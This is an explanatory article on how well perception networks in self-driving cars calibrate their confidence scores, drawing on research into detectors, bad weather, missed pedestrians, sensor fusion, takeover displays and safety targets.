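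Within most families, the larger networks were slightly worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues would have predicted, but they made fewer errors. The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. For one network design, the ECE after a standard correction was about 1.8 points whether the network was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. The researchers concluded that architecture probably matters more than the amount of pretraining data.

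*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks with three established ones on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 9.4 points versus 3.8), because its scores were too low.

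In a car, an underconfident classifier is safer than an overconfident one. Fewer of its wrong answers pass a given confidence threshold, but more of its correct answers fall below the threshold and trigger the fallback.

The underconfidence may also disappear when engineers adapt a network to a specialised task. Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on four collections of medical images, such as chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The less accurate networks were again worse calibrated, and convolutional networks did better than transformers. The researchers suspect that the good results on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar images. Carmakers also retrain networks on specialised images, so they cannot assume that a driving network will show either the old overconfidence or the new underconfidence.

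### Photographs that differ from the training images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), a large comparison of methods for improving calibration, found that both accuracy and calibration got worse as the test data moved away from the training data. A method that improved calibration on data similar to the training data did not necessarily help once the data changed.

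Minderer and colleagues saw the same decline when they added blur, pixelation and other defects to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. But the calibration of Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers declined so slowly that their loss of accuracy was probably the more serious problem. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean photographs but better calibrated on damaged ones. The families that were best calibrated on familiar images were generally also the best calibrated on unfamiliar ones, a more encouraging result than Ovadia and colleagues found when they compared correction methods.

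Hekler and colleagues found that the ECE of older networks rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points on a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's, while the ECE of newer networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points. The newer networks were better calibrated on these photographs than on the original ones, even though they made more errors.

This happens because unfamiliar images usually reduce accuracy more than they reduce confidence. An overconfident network therefore becomes more overconfident, while an underconfident one becomes better calibrated at first and may then become overconfident. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, and fog lowers these figures to 72% and 70%. The gap shrinks from nine percentage points to two, but the error rate doubles from 14% to 28%. A falling ECE in bad weather therefore doesn't show that the car is safer.

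### Object detectors

A car's camera image contains many objects, and a detector has to find them as well as classify them. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. Testers usually count a box as correct if its class matches that of a labelled object and it overlaps that object's box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual minimum is 0.5. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a box can be 41% too wide and 41% too tall and still just pass, as can a box of the right size that is off by 18% in both directions.

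A detector's calibration error compares its confidence scores with the share of its boxes that are correct. *Beyond Classification* (2023) found that modern detectors are miscalibrated unless their scores are corrected afterwards. It also found that two detectors with the same accuracy on medium-sized objects differed in how well calibrated they were on them. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) recommends measuring the error by box position and size as well as by score. A detector could, for instance, be overconfident about small boxes at the edge of the image and underconfident about large ones in the middle.

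Whether a detector is overconfident or underconfident can depend on the processing stage at which its confidence is measured. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, was underconfident about objects in its raw predictions but overconfident after the processing that produces the final list of boxes. A calibration test of the raw predictions may therefore not apply to the boxes that the planner receives.

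Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on images from clear days and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The next table compares the clear-day and night tests. The middle column gives the share of "person" boxes that were correct, and the last column gives the share of people the detector found.

| Detector | ECE in points, day → night | "Person" boxes that were correct | People found |
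|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6 → 1.4 | 69% → 73% | 45% → 25% |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0 → 1.4 | 74% → 78% | 54% → 32% |
| YOLO11m | 2.1 → 1.4 | 75% → 74% | 55% → 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 → 25.6 | 35% → 31% | 59% → 39% |
| DETR | 43.8 → 57.9 | 34% → 35% | 55% → 31% |

The three YOLO detectors have a very low expected calibration error (ECE), and it is slightly lower at night than by day. Mahin and colleagues interpret this as steady agreement between confidence and correctness even in poor visibility. That holds only for the boxes the detectors output, and at night they missed between 64% and 75% of the people. ECE does not count these misses, and it did not rise because the remaining boxes were about as reliable as by day.

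The low figures may also understate the YOLO detectors' calibration error at high confidence. Detectors can produce many boxes with scores close to zero, nearly all of which match no object. These boxes are almost perfectly calibrated, so including them in a test can hide a much larger error among the few boxes with high scores.

Faster R-CNN and DETR were badly calibrated in all conditions, and worse in every kind of bad weather than on clear days. DETR's results are weak evidence about that type of detector in general, because the version tested performed poorly even in clear weather, with an average precision of 28 out of 100 against 56 to 68 for the others. The day and night images also come from different collections, so lighting was not the only difference between the tests.

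### Detectors that locate objects in three dimensions

A planner needs to know an object's position on the road as well as in the image. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested a multi-camera detector and a lidar detector on undisturbed data and on data with ten kinds of simulated disturbance, each at three levels of severity. Before any correction, the camera detector's calibration error rose from 8.6% on undisturbed data to an average of 13.0% on disturbed data, and the lidar detector's rose from 15.5% to 22.5%. The lidar detector was clearly more accurate on undisturbed data, so here too better accuracy did not bring better calibration.

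A stricter measure in the same study compares the score with how accurately the detector located the object. A detection with no position error counts fully, one a metre off counts half, and one two metres off counts as nothing. Under this measure, the camera detector's error on undisturbed data rose from 8.6% to 27.2%, while the lidar detector's rose only from 15.5% to 17.4%. Cameras do not measure distance directly, which probably explains much of the difference. A camera detector's high score may therefore be justified as confidence that a pedestrian is present but far too high as confidence in the pedestrian's position, which braking depends on.

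Beemelmanns and colleagues trained the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore, where its calibration error was 10.1%. They do not report the detector's calibration error in Boston, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the change of city.

None of these averages gives the error rate of boxes with a score of 99%. Beemelmanns and colleagues averaged their results over thresholds from 5% to 60%, because higher thresholds would leave too few detections of rare objects. Their results show that a detector's scores become less trustworthy in unfamiliar conditions, but not how much less trustworthy the highest scores become. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new surroundings, reports that a detector can become either overconfident or underconfident there, and that the error can vary with the class, the size of the object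 and the region.

### Objects that have no score

A detector scores many candidate boxes and discards those below a threshold. If every candidate for a pedestrian scores below it, or if the detector never proposes a box in the right place, the pedestrian doesn't appear in the list of detections. The planner then receives nothing about the pedestrian, as if the road were empty, rather than a low-confidence detection such as "pedestrian, 10%".

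Calibration error doesn't measure missed objects, because it averages only over the boxes the detector outputs. Suppose there are 100 pedestrians and the detector outputs 40 "pedestrian" boxes, each with a score of 95%, of which 38 are correct. The calibration error is zero even though the detector missed 62 people.

According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues criticised the usual tests of detector calibration in 2024 for neglecting missed objects. They also objected that these tests often measure calibration on one set of boxes and accuracy on another, so neither result applies to the boxes a car would actually use. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* had already recommended measures that include the network's "background" class. Under such measures, a missed pedestrian counts as an error like any other, because the network has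 classified part of the image containing a person as background, sometimes with high confidence.

Misses can greatly outnumber wrong boxes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a version of Faster R-CNN on one driving dataset and tested it on another. At the thresholds that a car would use, and with a very lenient overlap requirement of 0.1, 13% of the detector's boxes were wrong, but it missed 58% of the objects.

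In their own work, which is still in progress, Taylor and colleagues set the threshold of a YOLO detector on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects in an average image. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. Lower thresholds brought the figure back to 20%, but the detector then produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for them all. The objects were still among the detector's candidates, but mixed with so many false ones that the score hardly helped to find them.

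Miss rates for single images somewhat exaggerate the danger. A car's camera captures the same pedestrian in many successive frames and, as Bloomfield and colleagues note, the car doesn't have to detect an object in every frame to keep track of it. But successive frames are similar, so whatever hides a person in one frame, such as dark clothing against a dark road, will often hide them in the next. Testers of tracking software therefore also count the objects it follows for less than 20% of their time in view.

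### Planners and models that use language

Some newer driving systems use an end-to-end planner, which is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a path for the car, instead of passing a list of objects to a separate planner. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports high expected calibration errors for such planners. The scores give the probability that the car can drive at each point on a map of its surroundings. In the paper's examples, areas off the road received high scores and the planned path led into them.

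Planned paths leave the drivable area much more often in difficult scenes. Three earlier planners scored between 93 and 97 out of 100 for staying on the drivable area across the full set of test scenes, but between 69 and 82 on a selection of hard and safety-critical scenes.

Overconfidence is only part of the reason. Ryu and colleagues measured the overall driving score of successive versions of their own planner on the hard scenes. The basic version scored 59.7. Adding a detailed map of the road surface, without any estimate of uncertainty, raised the score to 66.6, and adding uncertainty estimates raised it to 69.2. The map therefore helped more than the uncertainty estimates did. Those estimates also mainly captured aleatoric uncertainty, from causes such as occlusion and distance, so they would not necessarily reveal a kind of scene that was missing from the training data.

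Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can include a confidence figure in their answers, such as "I am 95% sure". This figure is generated text rather than a softmax score. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models gave confidence figures of nearly 100% for objects that were not in the picture, and another that found persistent overconfidence in two older models, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision. These results are for general-purpose models, not ones adapted for driving, so they don't indicate how often a driving model would be wrong on the road. They are still a reason to test a driving model's confidence figures before any other component relies on them.

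### Errors caused on purpose

Researchers can also produce high-confidence errors deliberately, with inputs known as adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known case. A network correctly classified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, the network classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

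That attack changed the pixels of a digital file, which is difficult to do inside a car's camera. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) instead put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in every test image taken from a stationary position and in about 85% of the video frames taken from a moving car. People could still see that it was a stop sign. But the researchers had trained the classifier themselves, and it was not part of a production car.

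In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign recognition systems of commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not carry over to other systems. The overall success rate was much lower than earlier academic results suggested.

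The researchers think one major reason is memory. Once many commercial systems have recognised a sign, they keep it in memory until the car has passed the place where it applies. If the classifier misreads an altered stop sign in 85% of frames, the system may still read it correctly in one of the others, and one correct reading can be enough. The same memory is a disadvantage when the sign is fake, because a single false reading can also persist.

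Such experiments show that a network can misclassify, with very high confidence, an image that any driver would read correctly, and that a test on ordinary images, however large, would not reveal this. Their success rates are not error rates for ordinary traffic, where few signs have been altered to mislead a car.

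## What does a self-driving car do with a confidence score?

A car's software can use a confidence score to combine evidence from several camera frames, or to decide whether to brake or call for human help. Engineers can also use the scores from past drives to choose which images to label next. All of these uses depend on wrong answers getting lower scores than right ones, so a high-confidence error undermines each of them.

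### Deciding whether to brake

Suppose perception reports a probability *p* that something is in the car's path, and the planner can either brake or drive on. A false alarm (here, a needless stop) costs *F*, and a miss (hitting a real obstacle) costs *M*. If the car drives on, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If it brakes, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, since the stop is needless only when nothing is there. Braking is cheaper when

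*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| A miss is as bad as | Brake if the obstacle probability is above | "Clear" score needed to drive on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 false alarms | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 100 false alarms | 0.99% | 99.01% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.10% | 99.90% |
| 10,000 false alarms | 0.01% | 99.99% |

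If missing an obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the chance of an obstacle is above about 0.1%. An output of "clear, 99%" leaves a 1% chance of an obstacle, so the car should brake. The expected harm of driving on equals that of ten needless stops, compared with just under one for braking.

Suppose the classifier is overconfident and outputs "clear, 99.99%" for images in which the road is clear only 99% of the time. The planner receives an obstacle probability of 0.01% and keeps the car moving. The score implies one obstacle in 10,000 such situations, but there are 100.

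Training can inflate scores this much without changing the winning class, so a test that only counts wrong classes won't reveal the problem.

Image classifiers normally output only the most probable class. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) points out that this treats every confusion as equally bad. In the paper's example, a network gives part of an image 60% for "street" and 40% for "dog". If mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse, the expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for answering "street" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for answering "dog". "Dog" is therefore the better answer, although it is less probable.

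In an earlier study, *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019), the researchers applied three sets of costs to a network that assigns each pixel of a street scene to a class. These are the results for people in the part of the image where the road usually is:

| Costs | Share of people's pixels found | Share of "person" pixels that were correct |
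|---|---|---|
| Other road users come first | 99.8% | 41% |
| All confusions are equally bad | 95.0% | 90% |
| The car's passengers come first | 70.1% | 94% |

The network and its scores were the same in all three cases, and the researchers chose the costs only to illustrate the effect. With the first set of costs, the network missed almost no one, but 59% of the pixels it marked as people showed something else. In the 2022 paper, Chan and colleagues warn that a car with very cautious settings would brake too often to be practical. They also surveyed the public about the costs and found highly significant differences between groups of respondents, so it isn't obvious whose costs a car should use.

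A cautious threshold catches many low-confidence errors, but not those made with sufficiently high confidence. If the network gives a real person a probability of only 0.01%, the expected harm of ignoring that person is a tenth of that of a needless stop, even when a miss is counted as 1,000 times worse. The car therefore doesn't stop, because the probability is wrong even though the calculation is correct.

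Underconfidence causes the opposite fault, unnecessary stops. If the classifier outputs "clear, 99%" when the road is clear 99.99% of the time, the same threshold makes the car stop 10,000 times for each real obstacle. A real planner also has milder options than a full stop, such as slowing down while more images arrive.

### Combining several frames

A car's tracking software can combine the scores from successive frames using Bayes' rule. The calculation is simplest with odds. The software takes the odds before seeing any image and multiplies them by the odds from each frame. If the starting odds are even and five frames each give "vehicle" 90%, or 9 to 1, the combined odds are 9⁵ = 59,049 to 1, or 99.998%.

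Multiplying the odds is valid only if the network's errors are independent from frame to frame. But successive frames look much alike, so an unusual pose that misleads the network in one will probably mislead it in the next. If all five frames share one cause of error, the last four add no information and the justified confidence stays near 90%.

Many cases lie between these extremes. Suppose each frame is wrong 10% of the time, and some of the errors come from a cause that makes all five frames wrong together, while the rest are independent. With two equally likely classes, this gives:

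| Scenes where a common cause makes all five frames wrong | Chance that five agreeing frames are right |
|---|---|
| None | 99.998% |
| 1% | 98.4% |
| 5% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 90% |

If frames share a cause of error in just one scene in 100, five agreeing frames are wrong nearly 1,000 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

Multiplying the odds from successive frames can also make a cautious braking rule ineffective. A car that brakes unless it is 99.9% confident the road is clear would brake after one frame of "clear, 99%". If it treats a second such frame as independent, the odds become 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1, or 99.99%, and it drives on. But the second frame may have been taken only a tenth of a second later and contain almost no new information.

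*On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Correia Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect in robots that build a labelled map from many views. In one example, a network assigns 51% to one class and 49% to another in each of 50 neighbouring views. Multiplying each class's probabilities across the views, then rescaling the two results to sum to 100%, gives the first class 88%.

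They then tested whether better single-image scores would solve the problem. They calibrated two networks on 21 scenes from a collection of indoor scans and built maps of 100 others. The table gives the calibration error averaged over classes, in percentage points, for pixels and for the small cubes that make up the maps.

| Network and correction | Error in single images | Error in the combined map |
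|---|---|---|
| Segformer, none | 12.4 | 45.1 |
| Segformer, calibrated on images | 11.4 | 45.0 |
| Segformer, calibrated on the map | 54.6 | 17.6 |
| ESANet, none | 18.7 | 29.2 |
| ESANet, calibrated on images | 15.9 | 29.4 |
| ESANet, calibrated on the map | 65.6 | 17.7 |

Calibrating the single images hardly changed the map's error. Calibrating the map directly reduced its error considerably but made the single-image scores far worse, presumably because those scores had to become underconfident to offset the repeated counting. The images showed rooms rather than roads, but the same arithmetic applies to a car. A good calibration result for one camera frame is therefore weak evidence that the score the planner receives after tracking is well calibrated.

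Multiplication also lets one overconfident frame outweigh several sensible ones. Suppose four frames each give "pedestrian" 80% (odds of 4 to 1), and a fifth gives "vehicle" 99.9% (odds of 999 to 1). The first four combine to odds of 256 to 1 for "pedestrian", so the result for all five is "vehicle" at 80%. Averaging the probabilities gives "pedestrian" at 64%. *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping* (2023) keeps the multiplication but first moderates extreme scores and gives less weight to frames with high epistemic uncertainty.

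Averaging can also understate confidence. Five frames at 90% average 90%, even when they are independent and together justify a much higher figure. Correia Marques and colleagues found that averaging tended to improve calibration, but a car that always averaged would sometimes hesitate unnecessarily.

The same problem arises when a car combines different sensors. If a camera and a lidar each assign "clear" 99% confidence and err independently, their agreement justifies 99.99% confidence. But if half of each sensor's errors happen at the same moments, for example in thick fog, the two sensors are wrong in about 0.5% of the cases in which they agree, 50 times more often than the combined score implies. Different sensors can still be a useful safeguard, but the planner shouldn't multiply their odds as if their errors were independent.

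### Asking a person for help

When a classifier's confidence is low, the car can ask the driver to take over or call a remote operator. The invented classifier from the reliability table got 900 of 10,000 outputs wrong. If the car requested help for every output with confidence below 98%, it would make 4,000 requests and cover 780 of the errors. It would not request help for the other 120, because their confidence was 98% or higher.

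A fallback inside the car has the same gap if it runs only when confidence is low. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes a pedestrian detector with a simple backup rule that treats any object under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. The rule is too cautious for constant use, so the car applies it only when the detector's confidence is low. If the detector confidently classifies a person as something else, the car never applies the rule, which would have correctly identified the person.

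Several experiments have tested whether showing drivers the car's uncertainty helps them. In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues put 34 people in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes, in fog of varying density. The participants did a search task on a tablet during the drive. For one group, an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell. Finally, a stopped vehicle appeared ahead, and the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit the vehicle.

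The drivers with the display handled the emergency better. Their shortest time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it, and they swerved less sharply. When the fog thickened, they shifted about 22% of their viewing time from the tablet to the road, while the other group hardly changed its behaviour. But the display took effort to watch, and the drivers who had it solved fewer search tasks even in clear weather.

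*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) found that an uncertainty symbol left drivers more time to collision when the automation failed. Results with other displays are more mixed. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) found that an interface showing the automation's limits improved drivers' attention only in some contexts. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) compared three ways of keeping a driver aware of the road during another task. According to a summary by Seeing Machines (2026), an uncertainty display on its own may reduce attention to driving and lead to misjudgements, and combining the display with interruptions to the other task looks more promising.

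Kunze and colleagues' results apply to a car that recognises when it is in difficulty. The heartbeat on their display followed the actual fog, and a seven-second warning at 70 mph means the system detected the stopped vehicle about 220 metres away. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study from Delft University of Technology, also used a takeover request seven seconds before a known collision. A car that confidently classifies the stopped vehicle as empty road makes no request, and its display would show a slow heartbeat. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, drivers with the display paid more attention to the tablet when the heartbeat was slow.

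Research on silent failures and on trust suggests how drivers might react to a confident error. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) exposed 38 people in a simulator to two faults. Drivers took over less often after a silent fault (the turn signals disappeared from the screens) than after an obvious one (a simulated ransomware attack). Both were screen faults rather than perception errors. *Do you trust me?* cites earlier findings that drivers who trust the automation more tend to take over later or not at all. Beller and colleagues' symbol raised trust, which is desirable if the symbol is accurate but could delay the driver's reaction to a confident error.

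The clearest test of displaying the wrong confidence comes from outside driving. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with suggestions from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The system's displayed confidence averaged 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for a second and 80% for a third.

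| Displayed confidence | Wrong advice followed | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (calibrated) | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 41% | 7.2 points |

Only 26% of people using the overconfident system noticed that its scores were too high. Underconfidence was similarly harmful, because people rejected more of the correct advice and gained only 6.5 points.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants how well calibrated the system was and gave them feedback on each practice answer. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence. People followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, so their overall results did not significantly improve. A driver has far less time to decide than someone looking at holiday photographs, and a wrong decision matters more. It seems optimistic to expect drivers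 to correct for a bad score that most people did not notice without such help.

### Choosing images to label

A fleet of cars records far more images than people can label, so engineers have to choose which ones to label. Salay and Czarnecki describe a method they call data harvesting, in which engineers collect low-confidence inputs, analyse them and use them to improve the dataset. They warn that one common indicator of confidence, the distance from the boundary between two classes, is less reliable for rarer inputs. Those are often the images that would improve the dataset most.

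In the same invented set of 10,000 outputs, 500 have a confidence below 50%. Engineers who review these find 290 errors, more than half of the outputs reviewed, but none of the 120 errors above 98%. If they also reviewed everything up to 90% and retraining fixed all the errors they found, 220 errors would remain, and the share of errors with confidence above 98% would rise from 13% to 55%. The classifier would be much better on average, but the errors that a car acts on without further checks would all remain.

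In practice, a network retrained on one low-confidence image of a person pushing a bicycle may also improve on similar images that it used to misclassify confidently. But if the network labels every such image "cyclist" with 99% confidence, a method that selects low-confidence images for retraining will never select any of them.

Engineers can find some confident errors by also reviewing a random sample of high-confidence outputs. In the example, a sample of 500 would contain about ten errors, compared with 290 among the 500 least confident outputs. This method is therefore slower, and it may still miss rare kinds of error. Engineers can also select images for reasons unrelated to the score, such as when a tracked object's class changes from frame to frame or a driver brakes when the software would have driven on.

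### Tests of how miscalibration affects driving

Two studies from 2026 let simulated vehicles act on different estimates of uncertainty. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, February 2026) compared two programs that predict where nearby road users will go. Trajectron++ uses only each object's position and motion. HAICU has the same basic design but can also use the probability that the object belongs to each class. A third, very simple predictor assumed that all road users keep their current speed and direction.

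Each predictor gives the planner a likely future position for every other vehicle and an area of uncertainty around that position. The planner keeps the car out of the area that should contain the other vehicle with a chosen probability, so it leaves more room when the prediction is less certain. The researchers tested the combinations on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark in which a poor decision affects what happens next and other road users react to the car. The predictions extended either three or eight seconds ahead.

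| Predictor | Driving score, 3 s | Driving score, 8 s | Time to collision, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.2 s |
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 2.5 s |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.7 s |

The driving scores have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06. At eight seconds, HAICU clearly did better than Trajectron++, but its lead over the simple predictor could be due to chance.

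Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's success to better-calibrated uncertainty, but the evidence for this is weaker than the driving scores suggest. nuPlan contains no class probabilities, so HAICU was tested without the information that distinguishes it. Its expected calibration error was slightly higher than that of Trajectron++ at three seconds and the same, 0.13, at eight seconds.

HAICU did better on another measure, negative log-likelihood, which penalises a predictor for giving a low probability to what happened. But the simple predictor was hundreds of times worse than the other two on that measure, and the planner still drove better with it than with Trajectron++. The study therefore shows that the choice of predictor greatly affects the planner's driving, but not that passing on class confidence caused the difference.

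A second experiment in the study tested calibration more directly. The researchers kept HAICU's predicted positions the same but multiplied the variance around them by factors from ¼ to 5 before passing it to the planner. The driving score was 0.73 with the original variance, rose to a high of 0.77 when the variance was cut to a third, and fell to 0.64 when it was multiplied by five. HAICU was evidently underconfident, and lowering its confidence further made the driving worse. Cutting the variance to a quarter raised the car's progress along its route from 0.60 to 0.70 but lowered the time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds, so part of the better score came from driving closer to others.

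*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, May 2026) compared predicted and actual collision risk in simulation. A small robot, limited to one metre per second, had to travel 36 metres along a corridor among pedestrians. Twenty times a second, it compared 400 possible movements over the next two seconds, estimated the collision risk of each and rejected any whose risk exceeded a limit.

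The researchers deliberately made the robot overconfident or underconfident about its own position and about the pedestrians' future positions, and ran each combination at least 100 times. A collision here means that the distance to a pedestrian fell below the combined radius of robot and person. These are the results in the most crowded of three scenarios:

| Pedestrians' positions | Robot's own position | Reached the goal | Travel time | Average predicted risk | Time in collision |
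|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 88% | 47 s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 47% | 47 s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 95% | 57 s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 67% | 47 s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

With overconfidence about both, the robot collided with people more than 50 times as often as predicted, even though the predicted risk of its plans stayed within its limit.

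When the robot was underconfident about only the pedestrians, it reached its goal most often but took ten seconds longer. In the medium scenario it needed 63 seconds, compared with 46 when it was overconfident about both. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, the vehicle rates every path as too risky and stops moving. A car that froze at a busy junction would not hit anyone while stopped, but it would block traffic and might never complete its trip.

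When the robot was underconfident about both positions, it sped up, its predicted risk halved, and it reached the goal in only 67% of runs. Serfling and colleagues call this probability dilution. Adding uncertainty as a safety margin can therefore make a vehicle drive less cautiously. Suppose a pedestrian is somewhere within four square metres and the robot's path covers one of them. The risk is 25%, and the robot goes around. If the software spreads the pedestrian's possible position over 100 square metres, the risk for the same path is only 1%, and the robot may drive straight through.

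The robot reached the goal in 78% of runs with default settings, and more often when it was overconfident about both positions, so the results do not show that overconfidence is always worse. The collision figures are averages over successful runs only. In all 12 combinations of scenario and setting, even those meant to be underconfident, the predicted risk was lower than the share of time in collision, so an engineer can't assume that more cautious inputs will produce a cautious risk estimate.

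Both studies concern uncertainty about where things are, rather than cases where a classifier assigns 99% confidence to the wrong class. They show that the uncertainty a planner receives can affect what it does, but they don't measure how many crashes a given amount of classifier overconfidence would cause.

### Planners without a class score

Some end-to-end planners don't list objects, so engineers have no class score, such as "pedestrian, 99%", to compare with a braking threshold or use to select images. Others still detect objects as an intermediate step and produce class scores for them.

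A planner without class scores may instead score several candidate paths or, like SUPER-AD, each point on a map. If the path scores must sum to one, each score is only relative to the other candidates, just as a softmax score is relative to the other classes. If the network misses a person on the road, every candidate path may lead through that person, and one of them can still score 99%.

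## Would a correctly calibrated 99% be safe enough?

Suppose a classifier is correctly calibrated, so that 99 of every 100 outputs with a score of 99% are right, and suppose it gives every object this score. If it classifies 20 objects ten times a second, it produces 720,000 outputs an hour. Of these, 7,200 are wrong, an average of two every second.

George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the National Academies committee, thinks machine learning is far from good enough for safety-critical systems. At the webinar Frueh covered, he said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95% or 97%, but that safety-critical systems should have error rates of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. He did not give a unit for this rate, and the choice of unit makes a large difference.

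### One error in a billion what?

If the target applies to each output, the example car needs an error rate ten million times lower:

| Error rate per output | Wrong outputs per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,200 | half a second |
| 1 in 10,000 | 72 | 50 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 0.72 | 1.4 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00072 | 1,400 hours |

But safety targets normally count failures per hour or per use. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses an average probability per flight hour. According to the National Academies, the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to do so for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

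The strictest targets also apply only to the worst failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European rules for vertical take-off aircraft reserve 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures in one category of aircraft, while a minor failure may have a probability of 10⁻³, or one in a thousand flight hours. Misclassifying a van as a truck for a tenth of a second hardly counts as even a minor failure. The 1% is the share of outputs that are wrong, while 10⁻⁹ is usually a rate of catastrophic failures, so their ratio doesn't show how far a car is from being safe.

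### Calibration within groups

Calibration is also an average over all outputs, so it can hide a high error rate for one kind of object. Suppose that 98% of a classifier's outputs concern easy objects, which it always gets right. The other 2% concern people pushing bicycles, and it gets half of those wrong. If it assigns 99% confidence to every output, it is perfectly calibrated, because its accuracy is 98% + 1% = 99%. In an hour it produces 720,000 outputs and makes 7,200 errors, all of them among the 14,400 outputs for people pushing bicycles.

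A stricter requirement is calibration within groups. For every confidence *p* and every group *g*,

P(output is correct | confidence = *p*, group = *g*) = *p*.

To meet this requirement without changing any of its answers, the classifier would have to assign 100% confidence to the easy objects and 50% to the people with bicycles. It would make as many errors as before, but the car could slow down for the people with bicycles.

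Testing a group takes little work once someone has thought of it. Among 20 independent pictures of people pushing bicycles, the tester would find about ten errors, whereas a score of 99% predicts 0.2. A tester who hadn't thought of testing bicycles separately might check 1,000 random outputs. These would include about 20 people with bicycles and about ten errors in total, which is what 99% predicts. A careful tester might notice the bicycles among the errors. But if the difficult objects made up one output in 100,000 instead of one in 50, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them.

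Testers can't solve this problem by checking every possible group. Twenty yes-or-no properties, such as "dark", "wet" or "carrying something", define more than a million combinations, and most would have no test images. If the groups are made as narrow as possible, each image is its own group, and the only calibrated scores are 100% and 0% because the answer is either right or wrong. Someone therefore has to choose which groups matter, and they can only choose from the groups they have thought of.

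*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) assesses a classifier within one "operational slice" at a time. Its example is a junction with traffic lights in a city, on a dry day, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one particular software version. Even this narrow slice doesn't specify what the pedestrians are doing, so a classifier could be calibrated within it and still fail on everyone pushing a bicycle there.

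Thomas Dietterich said at the same webinar that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Calibration over all outputs is also an average measure.

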